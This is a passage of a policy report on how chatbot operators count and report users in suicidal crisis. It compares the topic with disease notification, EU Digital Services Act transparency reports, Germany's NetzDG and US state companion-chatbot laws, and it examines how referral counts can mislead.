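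| | Disease notification | Drug and device reports | Chatbot statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Doctors and laboratories | Mostly manufacturers | The operator |
| Basis for a case | Examination or laboratory test | Someone suspects the product | Text that the user typed |
| Could the reporter be at fault? | Usually not | Yes | Yes |
| Denominator | The population of an area | Usually missing | The operator's own users |
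| Second source | Often, when doctor and laboratory both report | Sometimes, from a doctor or patient | Rarely |
| Follow-up with the person | Yes, by the health department | Sometimes | None through aggregate statistics |

To diagnose a disease, a doctor can examine the patient, ask questions and order a test, while a chatbot operator infers a person's state of mind from text. There is no laboratory test for suicidal intent, so "confirmed" could not mean what it means for measles. Defining a case only by what is in the conversation, such as a stated intention together with a method or a date, would reduce this difficulty. Trained readers could check whether a chat meets that definition without deciding whether the writer was really in danger. An operator could also borrow the three levels of certainty, with explicit statements in the highest and fiction or ambiguous remarks in the lowest.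 But the resulting figure would count conversations with certain features, and presenting it as the number of suicidal people would be a mistake.

A more serious difference is the reporter's self-interest. A laboratory loses nothing by reporting salmonella, and doctors who fail to report are usually busy or unsure of the rules. A chatbot operator that reports a high figure may face bad publicity and lawsuits, and it writes the software that produces the figure. Self-interest also affects some disease reporting, since *Infectious Disease Underreporting Is Predicted by Country-Level Preparedness, Politics, and Pathogen Severity* lists politics among the predictors of under-reporting by countries. But most disease reporting depends on neutral reporters, which a chatbot law could not count on.

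Infections that patients catch in hospital are a better comparison on this point. American hospitals report bloodstream infections linked to catheters in large veins, even though their own care may be to blame. They also report how many days patients had these catheters, so officials can calculate a rate, adjust it for the type of ward and hospital, and publish comparisons. Federal officials check some hospitals' reports against medical records. A chatbot law could likewise have an outside body set the definition and an auditor independently label a sample of conversations. The Irish practice of sending in trained staff would give outsiders even more control over the count.

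CSTE's role would also work well in chatbot reporting. OpenAI and Anthropic each chose their own categories, just as the high-incidence states had chosen their own ways of counting Lyme disease. An outside body could set one definition for all operators, revise it on a fixed date each year, and require operators to use both the old and new versions for a time after a change. This body would not have to be a health agency, although California's chatbot law already requires operators to report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention.

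The urgency of disease reporting would apply only partly to chatbots. A death linked to a chatbot might call for a report within days, while prevalence figures could wait for a quarterly publication. But the shortest deadlines for disease exist because officials can isolate a patient or vaccinate contacts, and a regulator can do nothing comparable for an anonymous user counted in a table. It can still act on the product, as in the melon recall, by asking the operator to withdraw a model or restore an earlier safeguard.

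## Platform transparency reports and whether they have informed policy

For years, social media companies have published counts of the posts they remove, first by choice and later because governments required it. These *transparency reports* resemble chatbot statistics more closely than disease notification does, because the company under scrutiny does the counting. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) is the largest scheme of this kind, and its strictest tier began to cover at least part of ChatGPT in August 2026.

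### What the DSA requires

The law puts its heaviest duties on services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. It calls them very large online platforms, such as Facebook, or very large online search engines, such as Google Search. The European Commission, the EU's executive, decides which services qualify and can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide revenue.

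| Duty | Who must comply | What outsiders get |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency reports (Articles 15, 24 and 42) | Most online services once a year, except small firms; very large ones every six months | Counts of official orders, complaints, removals and appeals. Very large services add moderators and error rates by language, and users by country |
| Reasons for each restriction (Articles 17 and 24) | Online platforms | One entry per decision in a public database, without the post or the user's name |
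| Risk assessment (Article 34) | Very large services, yearly | A published version, with confidential parts removed |
| Independent audit (Article 37) | Very large services, yearly, at their own expense | The same |
| Data access (Article 40) | Very large services | Vetted researchers can request internal data, and others can collect what is already public |

The risk assessments must cover effects on minors and on "users' physical and mental well-being", according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

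Companies chose their own formats for the first transparency reports. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) replaced these with common templates, which the largest services first used for the second half of 2025. These services must publish in a machine-readable format within two months of the end of each half-year and keep every version online for five years. A company may correct a report if it labels the new version. Snap, which owns Snapchat, published its first report on the templates in February 2026 and replaced it on 1 April with its *European Union DSA Transparency Report (Version 2.0)* (2026).

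In the templates, companies report the accuracy, precision and recall of each automated system that removes content, and explain how they calculated them. Accuracy here means the share of all items that the system sorts correctly. The templates also include a category for self-harm. A report by the wedding website Hitched, which follows the Commission's scheme, divides this category into suicide, self-mutilation and content promoting eating disorders.

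That category would still miss nearly all the conversations that a chatbot law is concerned with. It counts the actions a company took on content that was illegal or broke its rules. Someone who tells a chatbot that he wants to die has usually broken no rule, and the company has nothing to remove. The closest measure to prevalence in the templates is exposure, such as the share of all views that went to prohibited content. But each company can choose its own measure of exposure, which it reports in a free-text box of up to 5,000 characters.

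### ChatGPT's status

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties. These include removing illegal content and protecting the privacy and security of minors, according to The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026). The first half-year entirely under the new duties will be January to June 2027, and the report covering it is due by the end of August.

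It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. OpenAI had declared 159.1 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU, but many conversations never involve a web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that the Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" and does not seem to have separated its functions. They compare it with Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network but not for its private messages. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, cites Politico's reporting that conversations remain largely uncovered. A request for the names of candidates in a local election should now fall under the DSA, but a conversation about whom to vote for may not. By the same logic, a request to find a nearby crisis clinic would be covered, but a long conversation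 about suicide might not be.

Article 34 may support wider coverage. It requires a company to assess risks from its service and "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function could be such a system. *Between Search and Platform* (2026), which two policy analysts at The Future Society wrote before the designation, argued that ChatGPT was a mixture of search engine and platform, partly because of its persistent conversations. The argument for including the chat function seems sound in practice, since users type into the same box whether or not ChatGPT searches the web, and one conversation can include answers with and without a search. But the Commission has not publicly adopted this argument, and a court might disagree.

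Even full coverage would not oblige OpenAI to publish how many users are in crisis. Risk assessments have no template, so the company would choose which figures to include, although its auditor and the Commission could ask for more. The search-engine label also does not by itself require OpenAI to send entries to the public database, because that duty applies to platforms. Researchers may have better prospects, since a vetted team studying risks to mental health could use Article 40 to request prevalence figures or the data needed to calculate them. What OpenAI had to provide would then depend on how the dispute over search and chat was resolved.

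ChatGPT was the first generative AI service in this tier, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*, and no other standalone chatbot seems to have been added by December 2026. Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, was already under investigation through X's designation.

### What OpenAI already reports in Europe

OpenAI has had to publish yearly DSA reports as an ordinary online service. Its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* lists the chat interface among the services covered, alongside ChatGPT Search and the video generator Sora. The company therefore already reports on moderation in the chat, whatever the designation turns out to mean.

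The report uses the Commission's templates, and several of its counting rules would surprise a casual reader. If OpenAI removes an item and also closes the user's account, it counts two actions. It records warnings to users in the column for suspensions of service. For each broad category of complaint, it reports the median of the subcategories' median response times, regardless of how many complaints each subcategory received. If users filed 1,000 notices about suicide content, with a median response time of 2 hours, and three about eating disorders, with a median of 100 hours, the self-harm category would show 51 hours, though a typical notice took about two.

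OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing all three rules. The rules also show that a company can follow a detailed template and still produce figures that outsiders easily misread.

Complaints from users are a poor guide to harm in private conversations. A person in despair is unlikely to fill in a form about the chatbot's reply, and nobody else sees the reply. In September 2025 researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, posed as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin and held two conversations with ChatGPT, one about self-harm and suicide and the other about eating disorders. They then submitted 20 complaints through the form that OpenAI provides for DSA complaints, and OpenAI did not respond to 19 of them, according to CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. Twenty complaints from one account are a small test, but the official statistics could easily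 hide such a problem, because the templates let a company exclude from its median response time any complaints on which it decided not to act.

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page, which collects the company's regular disclosures, has no count of mental health conversations, but it does give half-yearly figures on other matters. Between January and June 2026, OpenAI sent 126,597 reports to the American clearinghouse for child exploitation and received 28 emergency requests for user data. US law requires companies to report child sexual abuse material they find, so OpenAI has a legal reason to count those reports.

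### Before and after the common templates

Early DSA reports were hard to compare because platforms calculated error rates differently. Tech Policy Press' *Is the Digital Services Act truly a transparency machine* reports that TikTok used the share of removed videos and ads that it reinstated after an appeal. X reported how often it overturned suspensions of any kind, and Google checked samples. If 100 of a platform's 1,000 removals are wrong but only 20 are reversed on appeal, TikTok's method gives an error rate of 2%, while a good random sample of the removals would give about 10%.

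In October 2025, 30 lawyers, researchers, campaigners and regulators met to review the reports. Verfassungsblog's *Hack the DSA* (2025), an account of the workshop, describes documents that were hard to find, covered different periods and sometimes had a "self-celebratory tone". Some links on the Commission's page did not work. One group built an independent archive of the risk reports in case companies changed them without notice. The group was small, its members had a professional interest in better data, and they met before the first reports on the new templates came out.

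In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) carried out the first systematic test of those reports. They compared the reports of eight large platforms for the second half of 2025 with all 630 million entries those platforms had sent to the public database. All eight platforms' reports had problems with formatting, timeliness, consistency or completeness.

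The two sources should largely agree on how often a platform acted on its own initiative against content that broke its rules. For several platforms they were far apart:

| Platform | Entries in the database | Actions in the report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 million | 171.81 million |
| Pinterest | 168.57 million | 184.34 million |
| TikTok | 169.18 million | 258.69 million |
| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.79 million |
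| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.01 million |
| YouTube, without ads | 0.17 million | 29.95 million |
| X | None | 20.87 million |

YouTube's report lists more than 170 times as many actions as its database entries do. Trujillo and colleagues say they cannot tell which source is more accurate or why the two differ. Companies may count actions differently in the report and the database. For example, a platform that closes an account with 500 posts could reasonably record one action or 501.

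Reporting of error rates was just as uneven. The law requires them for each of the EU's 24 official languages, but Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube broke them down by country, Pinterest gave no breakdown, and X covered only seven languages. Facebook reported an accuracy of 100% and a recall of 52%. Both figures can be correct when violations are rare. If 0.1% of posts break a rule, software with Facebook's reported precision and recall would sort about 99.95% of all posts correctly while missing nearly half of the violations. Accuracy is therefore close to useless as a measure of how well software detects anything this rare, including suicidal intent among chatbot users.

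YouTube reported a recall of 0.15% for users' videos and comments, and 99.96% for ads. Taken literally, the first figure means that YouTube's software misses almost every violation by users. More likely, YouTube used a different definition or made a mistake, but the figure appears in an official report meant to inform the public.

Some user counts were also doubtful. YouTube declared 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents. Businesses and tourists can count as users too, but including all of them raises the total to only about 28.5 million. Google, which owns YouTube, blamed unclear guidance and the difficulty of recognising one person on several devices. If a chatbot operator overcounted its users in this way but correctly counted those in crisis, it would understate the share of users in crisis.

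The templates let Trujillo and colleagues compare the platforms by computer, whereas earlier researchers had done much of this by hand. But companies still interpreted terms such as "automated" differently. *Hack the DSA* warns that rigid templates could lead to "cosmetic compliance" and favors flexible guidance. For a few statistics about crises, though, flexibility seems riskier, because the figures can't be compared if each company chooses its own definitions. Trujillo and colleagues propose more precise definitions and an automatic check of every file before publication. Tessa, Amram and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation*, go further and suggest checking the public figures against the platforms' internal data. A regulator could then catch an operator that left out whole groups of conversations, which comparing two public reports would miss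 if both left them out.

### Germany's earlier law

Germany made transparency reports compulsory before the DSA did. Its Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) took full effect in January 2018. It required large social networks to remove clearly illegal posts within 24 hours of a complaint and to publish a report every six months if they received more than 100 complaints a year.

In their first NetzDG reports, covering the first half of 2018, YouTube and Twitter (now X) each counted more than 200,000 complaints, while Facebook counted 886 despite its large German audience. Facebook had put the NetzDG complaint form on a separate page that was hard to find, and most users instead clicked the ordinary "report" button beside a post. Facebook checked those complaints against its own rules and left them out of its NetzDG figures.

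In July 2019 Germany's Federal Office of Justice fined Facebook €2 million for publishing incomplete figures. The office argued that the report gave the public a distorted picture of how much illegal content users had complained about and how the company had handled it. Facebook objected that the law was unclear.

The regulator could spot the problem because it had comparable reports from other networks. If only Facebook had published a report, 886 complaints might have suggested a well-run service. A chatbot operator could produce a similarly low number by counting only conversations in which users pressed an "I need help" button. The case also shows that a fine is a realistic penalty for an incomplete report. But the fine was for how Facebook counted complaints, and it is not evidence that the reports made anyone safer.

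### Reported figures and enforcement

ChatGPT's designation under the DSA is the clearest case of a published number having legal consequences. The DSA requires platforms and search engines to publish their average monthly users in the EU at least every six months. OpenAI reported 11.2 million for ChatGPT search, then 41.3 million for the six months to March 2025, according to Digital Watch's *ChatGPT search grows rapidly in Europe*. The number later passed 45 million, and the Commission relied on OpenAI's declaration when it designated the service.

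This worked because the law already specified what to count, how often to publish it, and what would happen above a certain threshold. The process was still slow. *Between Search and Platform* noted in January 2026 that ChatGPT had passed the threshold, at least seven months before the Commission acted.

Regulators have also used transparency reports as grounds for questioning companies. When the Commission opened formal proceedings against X in December 2023, it cited the company's risk assessment and transparency report among the evidence. In May 2024 it demanded more information after X's next report, compared with the previous one, showed that the company had cut its content moderators by almost 20% and its coverage of EU languages from 11 to seven.

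In December 2025 the Commission issued the first fine against X, €120 million, over its blue verification badges, its advertising archive and its obstruction of researchers' access to public data. The figures in X's reports had helped start the inquiry and prompted a follow-up, but the fine was not based on them.

In a case closer to mental health, the Commission opened proceedings in April 2024 over TikTok Lite, an app that gave users in France and Spain points for watching videos. TikTok had launched the rewards without first submitting an assessment of risks such as addiction, especially among children. It suspended them within days and later promised to withdraw them from the EU permanently. The Commission could intervene quickly, apparently without relying on published statistics, because TikTok had a duty to assess the risks. The threat of an immediate ban gave TikTok a reason to comply.

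There is good evidence that transparency reports can trigger enforcement when a figure crosses a legal threshold or is obviously incomplete. There is much less evidence that an alarming but complete figure about harm has triggered enforcement.

### Reported figures and new laws

Bad reports have led to better rules on reporting. Germany amended NetzDG in 2021, after an official evaluation, to require more detail and give researchers a right to request data. The European Commission introduced its templates because the early DSA reports "varied widely in format", as it acknowledges in *Commission harmonises transparency reporting rules under Digital Services Act*. Both changes affected only the laws about reporting.

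Laws on the harms themselves are harder to trace to a company's regular statistics. Facebook had published figures on its removal of suicide and self-injury content since 2019, but they drew little attention in parliaments. In September 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* reported on the company's internal research into Instagram's effects on teenage girls, which former employee Frances Haugen had leaked. Haugen testified to the US Senate the next month, and also to the British parliamentary committee examining the draft Online Safety Bill.

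The leaked research concerned how users felt, while the regular reports mostly counted posts Facebook had removed. Legislators could do little with a count of several million removed posts, because it could mean either that the company was diligent or that the problem was large. A count of crisis referrals would be ambiguous in the same way. The difference in what was measured cannot explain all of the leak's influence, because the leak also came with a witness and the suggestion of a cover-up.

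### Do companies behave better when they must publish?

No convincing study seems to show that DSA reports have made platforms safer. Their effect would be hard to isolate, because the DSA imposed reporting, audits and new safety duties on the same companies at about the same time. Research on disclosure rules for restaurants, factories, water suppliers and hospitals is more informative.

Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display hygiene grades near the entrance in 1998. The economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie found in 2003 that inspection scores rose, customers responded to the grades, and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20%. This became a standard example of successful disclosure. But Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader re-examined the evidence in 2019 and traced the apparent fall in illness to a salmonella outbreak that had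 raised the numbers in southern California before grading began. They found no good evidence that the grades had reduced illness. Chatbot figures could mislead in the same way, since a fall after the first publication may only mean that publication began when the numbers were unusually high.

American factories have had to report their releases of toxic chemicals since the late 1980s. When the government published the first data in 1989, companies on the list lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value that day, according to a study by James Hamilton. Investors may have expected lawsuits or stricter regulation. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen later found that the firms whose share prices fell most then cut their reported emissions more than others in their industries.

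Some of the reported improvement was not real. Factories had to report only if they used more than a certain amount of a chemical, and Lori Bennear estimated that up to 40% of the reported fall in Massachusetts might reflect plants that had dropped below the threshold and stopped reporting. Scott de Marchi and Hamilton compared the reports with data from air monitors and found that large declines in reported emissions did not always match declines in measured pollution. The monitors were valuable because the factories did not control them. Outsiders could similarly check the quality of chatbots' responses by testing them with simulated users, but these tests cannot check how many real users are in crisis.

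The best evidence that public reporting can improve performance comes from drinking water. From 1998, American water suppliers had to tell customers each year about contaminants and violations, and larger suppliers had to mail the report to every household. Bennear and Olmstead compared Massachusetts suppliers large enough to face the mailing requirement with smaller ones, and estimated that the requirement reduced violations by 30–44%. Most households cannot switch water suppliers, so the suppliers were probably responding to embarrassment or political pressure.

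Publishing figures can also backfire. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania published death rates for heart bypass surgery by hospital and surgeon. David Dranove and colleagues found that surgeons responded partly by choosing healthier patients, and that sicker patients ended up worse off. A chatbot operator could just as easily cut its published count of suicidal conversations by making the chatbot refuse to discuss suicide. Users would learn to avoid certain words, and the figures would improve even though people got less help.

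Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil compared many disclosure schemes in *Full Disclosure* (2007) and concluded that information works best when it reaches people as they make a decision and fits the way they already decide, as a hygiene grade on a restaurant door does. Few people would consult a spreadsheet on a company's compliance page before opening ChatGPT. Journalists, investors, state attorneys general and schools choosing a product are more likely to read chatbot statistics. The water and factory studies suggest that publishing the figures for these readers could have some effect, provided that the figures are comparable between companies and somebody outside can check part of them.

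### What researchers have gained

The best-supported benefit of the DSA's reports is that researchers can use them. *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023) covered 353 million entries from the database's first 100 days. *Trading nuance for scale* (Papaevangelou and Votta, 2025) used 439 million entries from eight platforms to study automation and how much of Europe each restriction applied to. *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026) examined the platforms' records around a major election. Before the database existed, outsiders had no comparable record of individual decisions across platforms.

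Much of this work has found faults in the data but revealed comparatively little about the platforms' effects on people. For example, X labelled almost all of its roughly 218,000 entries for late 2025 as concerning synthetic media and marked them as decided without automation on the day the content appeared, which Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible. X's entries had shown similar inconsistencies since the database began, and two years of published criticism had not led the company to fix them.

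The database also leaves out the posts themselves to protect users, so researchers can't check whether a platform was right to remove them. Vetted access is meant to fill this gap, but researchers could apply for it only from 29 October 2025, more than a year and a half after the DSA took full effect. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch is already using it to study whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites. From January 2027, researchers should be able to make similar requests to OpenAI.

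### What became of OpenAI's figures

OpenAI's October 2025 prevalence estimates are a small example of the effect a published figure can have. Journalists and critics cited them immediately, and the three former officials at Georgetown Law used them to argue for mandatory and better-defined reporting. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a panel of experts for governments, also cited them in its discussion of mental health. The estimates gave these writers a sense of scale that no survey could have provided.

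They came too late to explain the first wave of political action:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2025 | The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sue OpenAI |
| September 2025 | The Federal Trade Commission opens its inquiry into companion chatbots; Raine's father and other parents testify to a Senate subcommittee |
| 13 October 2025 | California's governor signs the state's chatbot law |
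| 27 October 2025 | OpenAI publishes its estimates |
| 28 October 2025 | Two senators introduce the GUARD Act, a bill to ban AI companions for minors |

The GUARD Act appeared a day after the estimates, too soon for them to have shaped its text. Individual deaths and parents' testimony seem to have mattered far more in this period. Legislators could draw on the estimates in later hearings and in the 2026 bills, but there is no clear public evidence that the numbers changed a provision or a vote. They may have made the problem look large enough to deserve attention, but that influence would leave little trace in official documents.

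No enforcement decision is known to rely on the estimates either. A regulator would struggle to use them because no law defines an acceptable rate, and a chatbot that treats people well could still have a high rate. The unpublished rate of bad responses would be more useful to an attorney general trying to show that a product is unsafe.

OpenAI published the estimates together with improvements it had already made, so the estimates can't have caused those improvements. Its later steps, such as the teen version of ChatGPT, followed lawsuits and official inquiries as well as publicity about the estimates, and nobody outside the company can tell how much each contributed. Researchers can cite the estimates but can't analyse them without the underlying counts and method.

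OpenAI published its mental health estimates for ChatGPT once, using its own definitions, and no legal consequence depended on the results. European law defines how the company must count ChatGPT search users and requires a new count every six months. The law imposes new duties at 45 million users, and the count has already changed what OpenAI must do.

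## What chatbot laws already require

By September 2026, twelve American states had passed laws on *companion chatbots*, roughly, chatbots that can keep up a human-like relationship with a user. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) found that all twelve require operators to tell users that they are talking to software, to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and to refer those users to help. At least four of the states (California, Colorado, Oregon and Washington) also require operators to report the number of crisis referrals every year.

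### How California's reporting duty changed

As it stood in July 2025, the bill that became California's SB 243 would have required operators to report two figures that were more informative to the Office of Suicide Prevention, part of the state health department: how often they had detected suicidal thoughts among users and how often the chatbot itself had raised the subject. Operators would also have had to undergo regular independent audits and post a summary online, according to *SB 243 (Padilla)* (2025), an analysis the Assembly Committee on Judiciary prepared for a hearing that month.

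By 4 September, amendments had removed both counts and the audits from the bill. The California Legislature's *SB 243 (Padilla and Becker)* (2025), which analyses the amended bill, lists a single count, the number of times the operator referred a user to a crisis service. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill with that count in it on 13 October.

Two objections could explain the change. The committee had warned that making companies count a particular kind of speech might raise free speech problems, and reported that the bill's author, Senator Steve Padilla, was interested in refining the clause. A coalition led by the trade group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce also complained that reporting and audits would add significant costs for general-purpose AI without making it much safer.

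As enacted, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires companion chatbot operators to report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention from 1 July 2027. Each report must give the number of crisis service referrals the operator issued in the previous calendar year and describe its procedures for handling suicidal thoughts, without any information about individual users. The office must post data from the reports on its website.

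The same section requires operators to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation". It doesn't require them to report what they measure, so the sentence may be left over from a version that did.

The California Department of Public Health's *State Highlights Mental Health Resources for California Youth* (2025) says the data will help the department understand the "scope and nuances" of suicide-related issues on these services and make policy recommendations. The descriptions of procedures could help with the nuances, but the scope will be harder to determine because the number of referrals doesn't show how many people are in distress.

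Adam Raine died at 16, and his parents sued OpenAI. ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times in its conversations with him, six times as often as he did, according to the Office of Senator Steve Padilla. California gave up a count of how often a chatbot raised the subject, which might have revealed such a pattern across many users. The count would have needed a careful definition, since some of the 1,275 mentions may have been attempts to dissuade him.

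OpenAI said in its court response that ChatGPT directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times. If those messages counted as referrals, his conversations would add more than 100 to the total California now requires companies to report, and would look like evidence that a safeguard was working.

### Where the number goes

The other three states differ from California mainly in who receives the report:

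| Law | Where the referral count goes | Deadline | What else operators must report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | Office of Suicide Prevention, which posts it | Yearly from 1 July 2027 | Procedures |
| Oregon SB 1546 | A public website | By 31 December each year | Procedures |
| Washington HB 2225 | The operator's website and app | None stated; the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Procedures and safeguards |
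| Colorado HB 26-1263 | Attorney general, whose department publishes the report | Yearly from 1 July 2027 | Procedures and any further measures the attorney general requires |

Oregon's bill originally sent the report to the state health authority. The Oregon Legislative Assembly's version of 16 February 2026 moved it to a public website, and the assembly's final *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) kept it there. Parents and journalists can read the figure without waiting for an agency, but no official is responsible for gathering the reports or noticing that one is missing. Researchers who reviewed early reports under Europe's Digital Services Act had trouble finding some of them, and Oregon's could end up just as scattered. Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) contrasts the public reports in those two states with California's report to an office, though California's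 office must also publish the data, which narrows the difference.

The February version would also have produced a different referral count, because it required the chatbot to repeat the referral for as long as the user kept expressing suicidal thoughts. The final law requires the operator to use clinical expertise to decide what further help to offer after the first referral. This is probably better for users, who may not want to be given the same phone number repeatedly, but the count will depend on how each operator treats repeated statements. Two operators could both follow good clinical advice and still report very different counts.

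None of the four laws requires operators to report how many active users they have or how many people received a referral. The California and Washington laws don't specify whether operators should count referrals only in that state or everywhere. Oregon's referral duty concerns users in Oregon, so its count presumably does too. If one company reports a worldwide total in California and another counts only Californians, the second company's total will look far smaller just because of the difference in counting.

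The figures will be old when they are published. A referral made in California in January 2026 does not have to be reported until July 2027. In Oregon, a report posted in December 2028 covers 2027, so a referral from January 2027 could stay unpublished for almost two years.

The first reports may also be incomplete. Mondaq's *Washington's New AI Companion Chatbot Law* points out that operators can't tell whether to include referrals they made before the law took effect. Oregon and Colorado have the same problem. Colorado's first reports are due in July 2027 and cover the previous year, according to PolicyRisk's *Colorado HB26-1263* (2026). California doesn't have this problem because operators there have had to make referrals since January 2026.

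A false or missing report could go unpunished in some states. California's SB 243 lets people sue if a violation has injured them, and the Assembly Committee on Judiciary explained that a procedural lapse without actual harm would not be enough. A wrong figure in a report to a state office will rarely injure any particular user, but California's prosecutors may be able to use the state's general unfair competition law.

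*2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) lists California's and Oregon's laws as enforced through private lawsuits, and Washington's as enforced through both private lawsuits and the attorney general. Any violation of Washington's law counts as an unfair practice under the state's consumer protection act, so the attorney general could pursue a company for a misleading report, much as Germany pursued Facebook.

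Public money for checking the figures is scarce. California's health department expects to collect and publish the data with its existing staff. The Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *HB 26-1263* (2026) estimates that the extra work will be "minimal" and need no new funds. Those estimates are plausible for posting a few dozen reports on a website, but not for testing whether the numbers are right.

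### Colorado and the remaining states

Colorado's law leaves the most room for adding requirements. The attorney general can require any further measures needed to judge the "efficacy and reliability" of an operator's safeguards and its procedures for detecting and responding to crises. A classifier's precision and recall seem to fit that description well, so the attorney general could require operators to report how many users in crisis their software misses, without a new law.

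Whether this happens depends on the rules. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* notes that the law gives no further detail on the extra measures, and lists the content of the annual report as one reason for writing rules. The office filed draft rules on 11 August 2026 and took comments until 26 October. Tobey and colleagues expect the final rules to influence regulators and courts in other states, since no other state with a companion chatbot law has comparable guidance. In discussing the draft, they focus on how operators should protect minors, including through testing and monitoring. An operator that already has to document such tests could report the results with little extra work.

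Tobey and colleagues do not list reporting among the requirements common to the twelve laws. Only some of the laws require operators to post their crisis procedures. New York's law, one of the earliest, requires a crisis procedure and regular reminders that the chatbot is not human, but does not require statistics. Hawaii's law uses the same words as California's to require evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal thoughts, but the comparison does not make clear whether operators in Hawaii must report anything. The other laws, in Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska and Rhode Island, all require crisis procedures, and several also cover dangers such as violence or eating disorders.

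### What a referral count hides

A referral count can rise because more users are in distress, because the software detects more of them, or because it refers more people who don't need help, and readers can't tell which from the total alone.

Imagine two operators that each handle 10 million conversations in a year and show at most one referral per conversation:

| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
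| Conversations with suicidal thoughts | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| Of these, conversations with a referral | 45,000 | 30,000 |
| Of these, conversations without one | 5,000 | 70,000 |
| Referrals in other conversations | 5,000 | 20,000 |
| Total referrals reported | 50,000 | 50,000 |

Both operators would report 50,000 referrals. Operator A gave a referral in 90% of the conversations that called for one, and operator B in 30%. B also gave referrals to four times as many people who had no suicidal thoughts. Adding the total number of conversations to the report would not reveal these differences, because the total is the same for both.

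Now suppose that operator B reports 80,000 referrals the following year. Its users may be in much worse shape. If conversations with suicidal thoughts doubled to 200,000 and the software still caught 30%, it would make 60,000 correct referrals and 20,000 mistaken ones. The software may instead have improved. If it caught 60% of the original 100,000 conversations, it would also make 60,000 correct referrals, with the same 20,000 mistaken ones. Or the software may have become worse, making the same 30,000 correct referrals as before but 50,000 mistaken ones. A legislator who saw only the rise from 50,000 to 80,000 could not tell which of these had happened.

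The total also depends on what counts as a referral, as it did in the tests of ChatGPT's teen version. SB 243 counts each "crisis service provider referral notification", which clearly includes a banner with a hotline number. It is less clear whether the term includes a sentence in the chatbot's reply advising the user to call one. An operator that put a helpline link under every message could report a very large number of referrals without detecting any users in crisis.

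The count still has some uses. If a companion app with millions of users reported 40 referrals in a year, a regulator would have good reason to ask whether its safeguards worked. The count could also reveal a sudden failure, such as a 90% fall in referrals in the month after an update, but only if the law required monthly figures. A fault that stopped all referrals for one month would reduce a yearly total by only about 8%, which could pass for ordinary fluctuation.

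### The incentive not to look

A reporting rule that counts only what software detects can reward a company for not looking. Under the July 2025 version of SB 243, an operator with no working classifier could truthfully have reported that it detected no suicidal thoughts. A competitor that looked hard for them would have reported a large number and received the newspaper coverage.

Legal risk also gives companies a reason to detect less. A company that has flagged a conversation will find it harder to argue in court that it did not know the user was in danger. Some of California's newest duties depend on what the operator knows or decides, so a company that detects less has fewer obligations.

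The enacted version of SB 243 partly reduces this problem. An operator must refer a user who expresses suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, so an operator that deliberately ignored such users would break the law. Someone injured as a result can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. But a user who never saw a referral may not realise the law required one, and the operator's report will not include the number of such users.

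Reporting referrals instead of detections also changes how a high number looks to readers, because many referrals can look like diligence rather than a large problem. A company that expects this reading has a reason to show the hotline too readily, and people who see it constantly may start to ignore it or avoid mentioning how they feel. If readers instead take the count as a measure of distress, the company could have a reason to show the hotline less often.

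An audit of recall would largely answer the objection. Suppose an independent team reads 5,000 randomly chosen conversations from each operator in which no referral was shown. On average, the team would find two or three conversations with suicidal thoughts in operator A's sample and about 35 in operator B's. Samples of this size are too small to measure A's recall precisely, but large enough to show that B misses far more people. Reading 5,000 conversations at three minutes each would take one person 250 hours, which a large company could easily afford, though long conversations would take more time.

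Publishing the audited recall next to the count would remove an operator's incentive to detect fewer cases. An operator that made its classifier stricter would report fewer referrals but also a lower recall. Auditors could also send scripted conversations from test accounts and record how many produced a referral. These tests are inexpensive and don't expose anyone's private chats, but the scripts may not resemble the way real people talk about suicide, and a company might learn to recognise them.

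None of the four state laws requires such an audit, though Colorado's attorney general could probably demand the results of one. The audits in the earlier version of SB 243 might not have helped either. They were meant to check whether operators complied with the law, and an auditor could have done that without reading any conversations, by confirming that a company had a procedure and had posted its numbers.

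### Adam's Law

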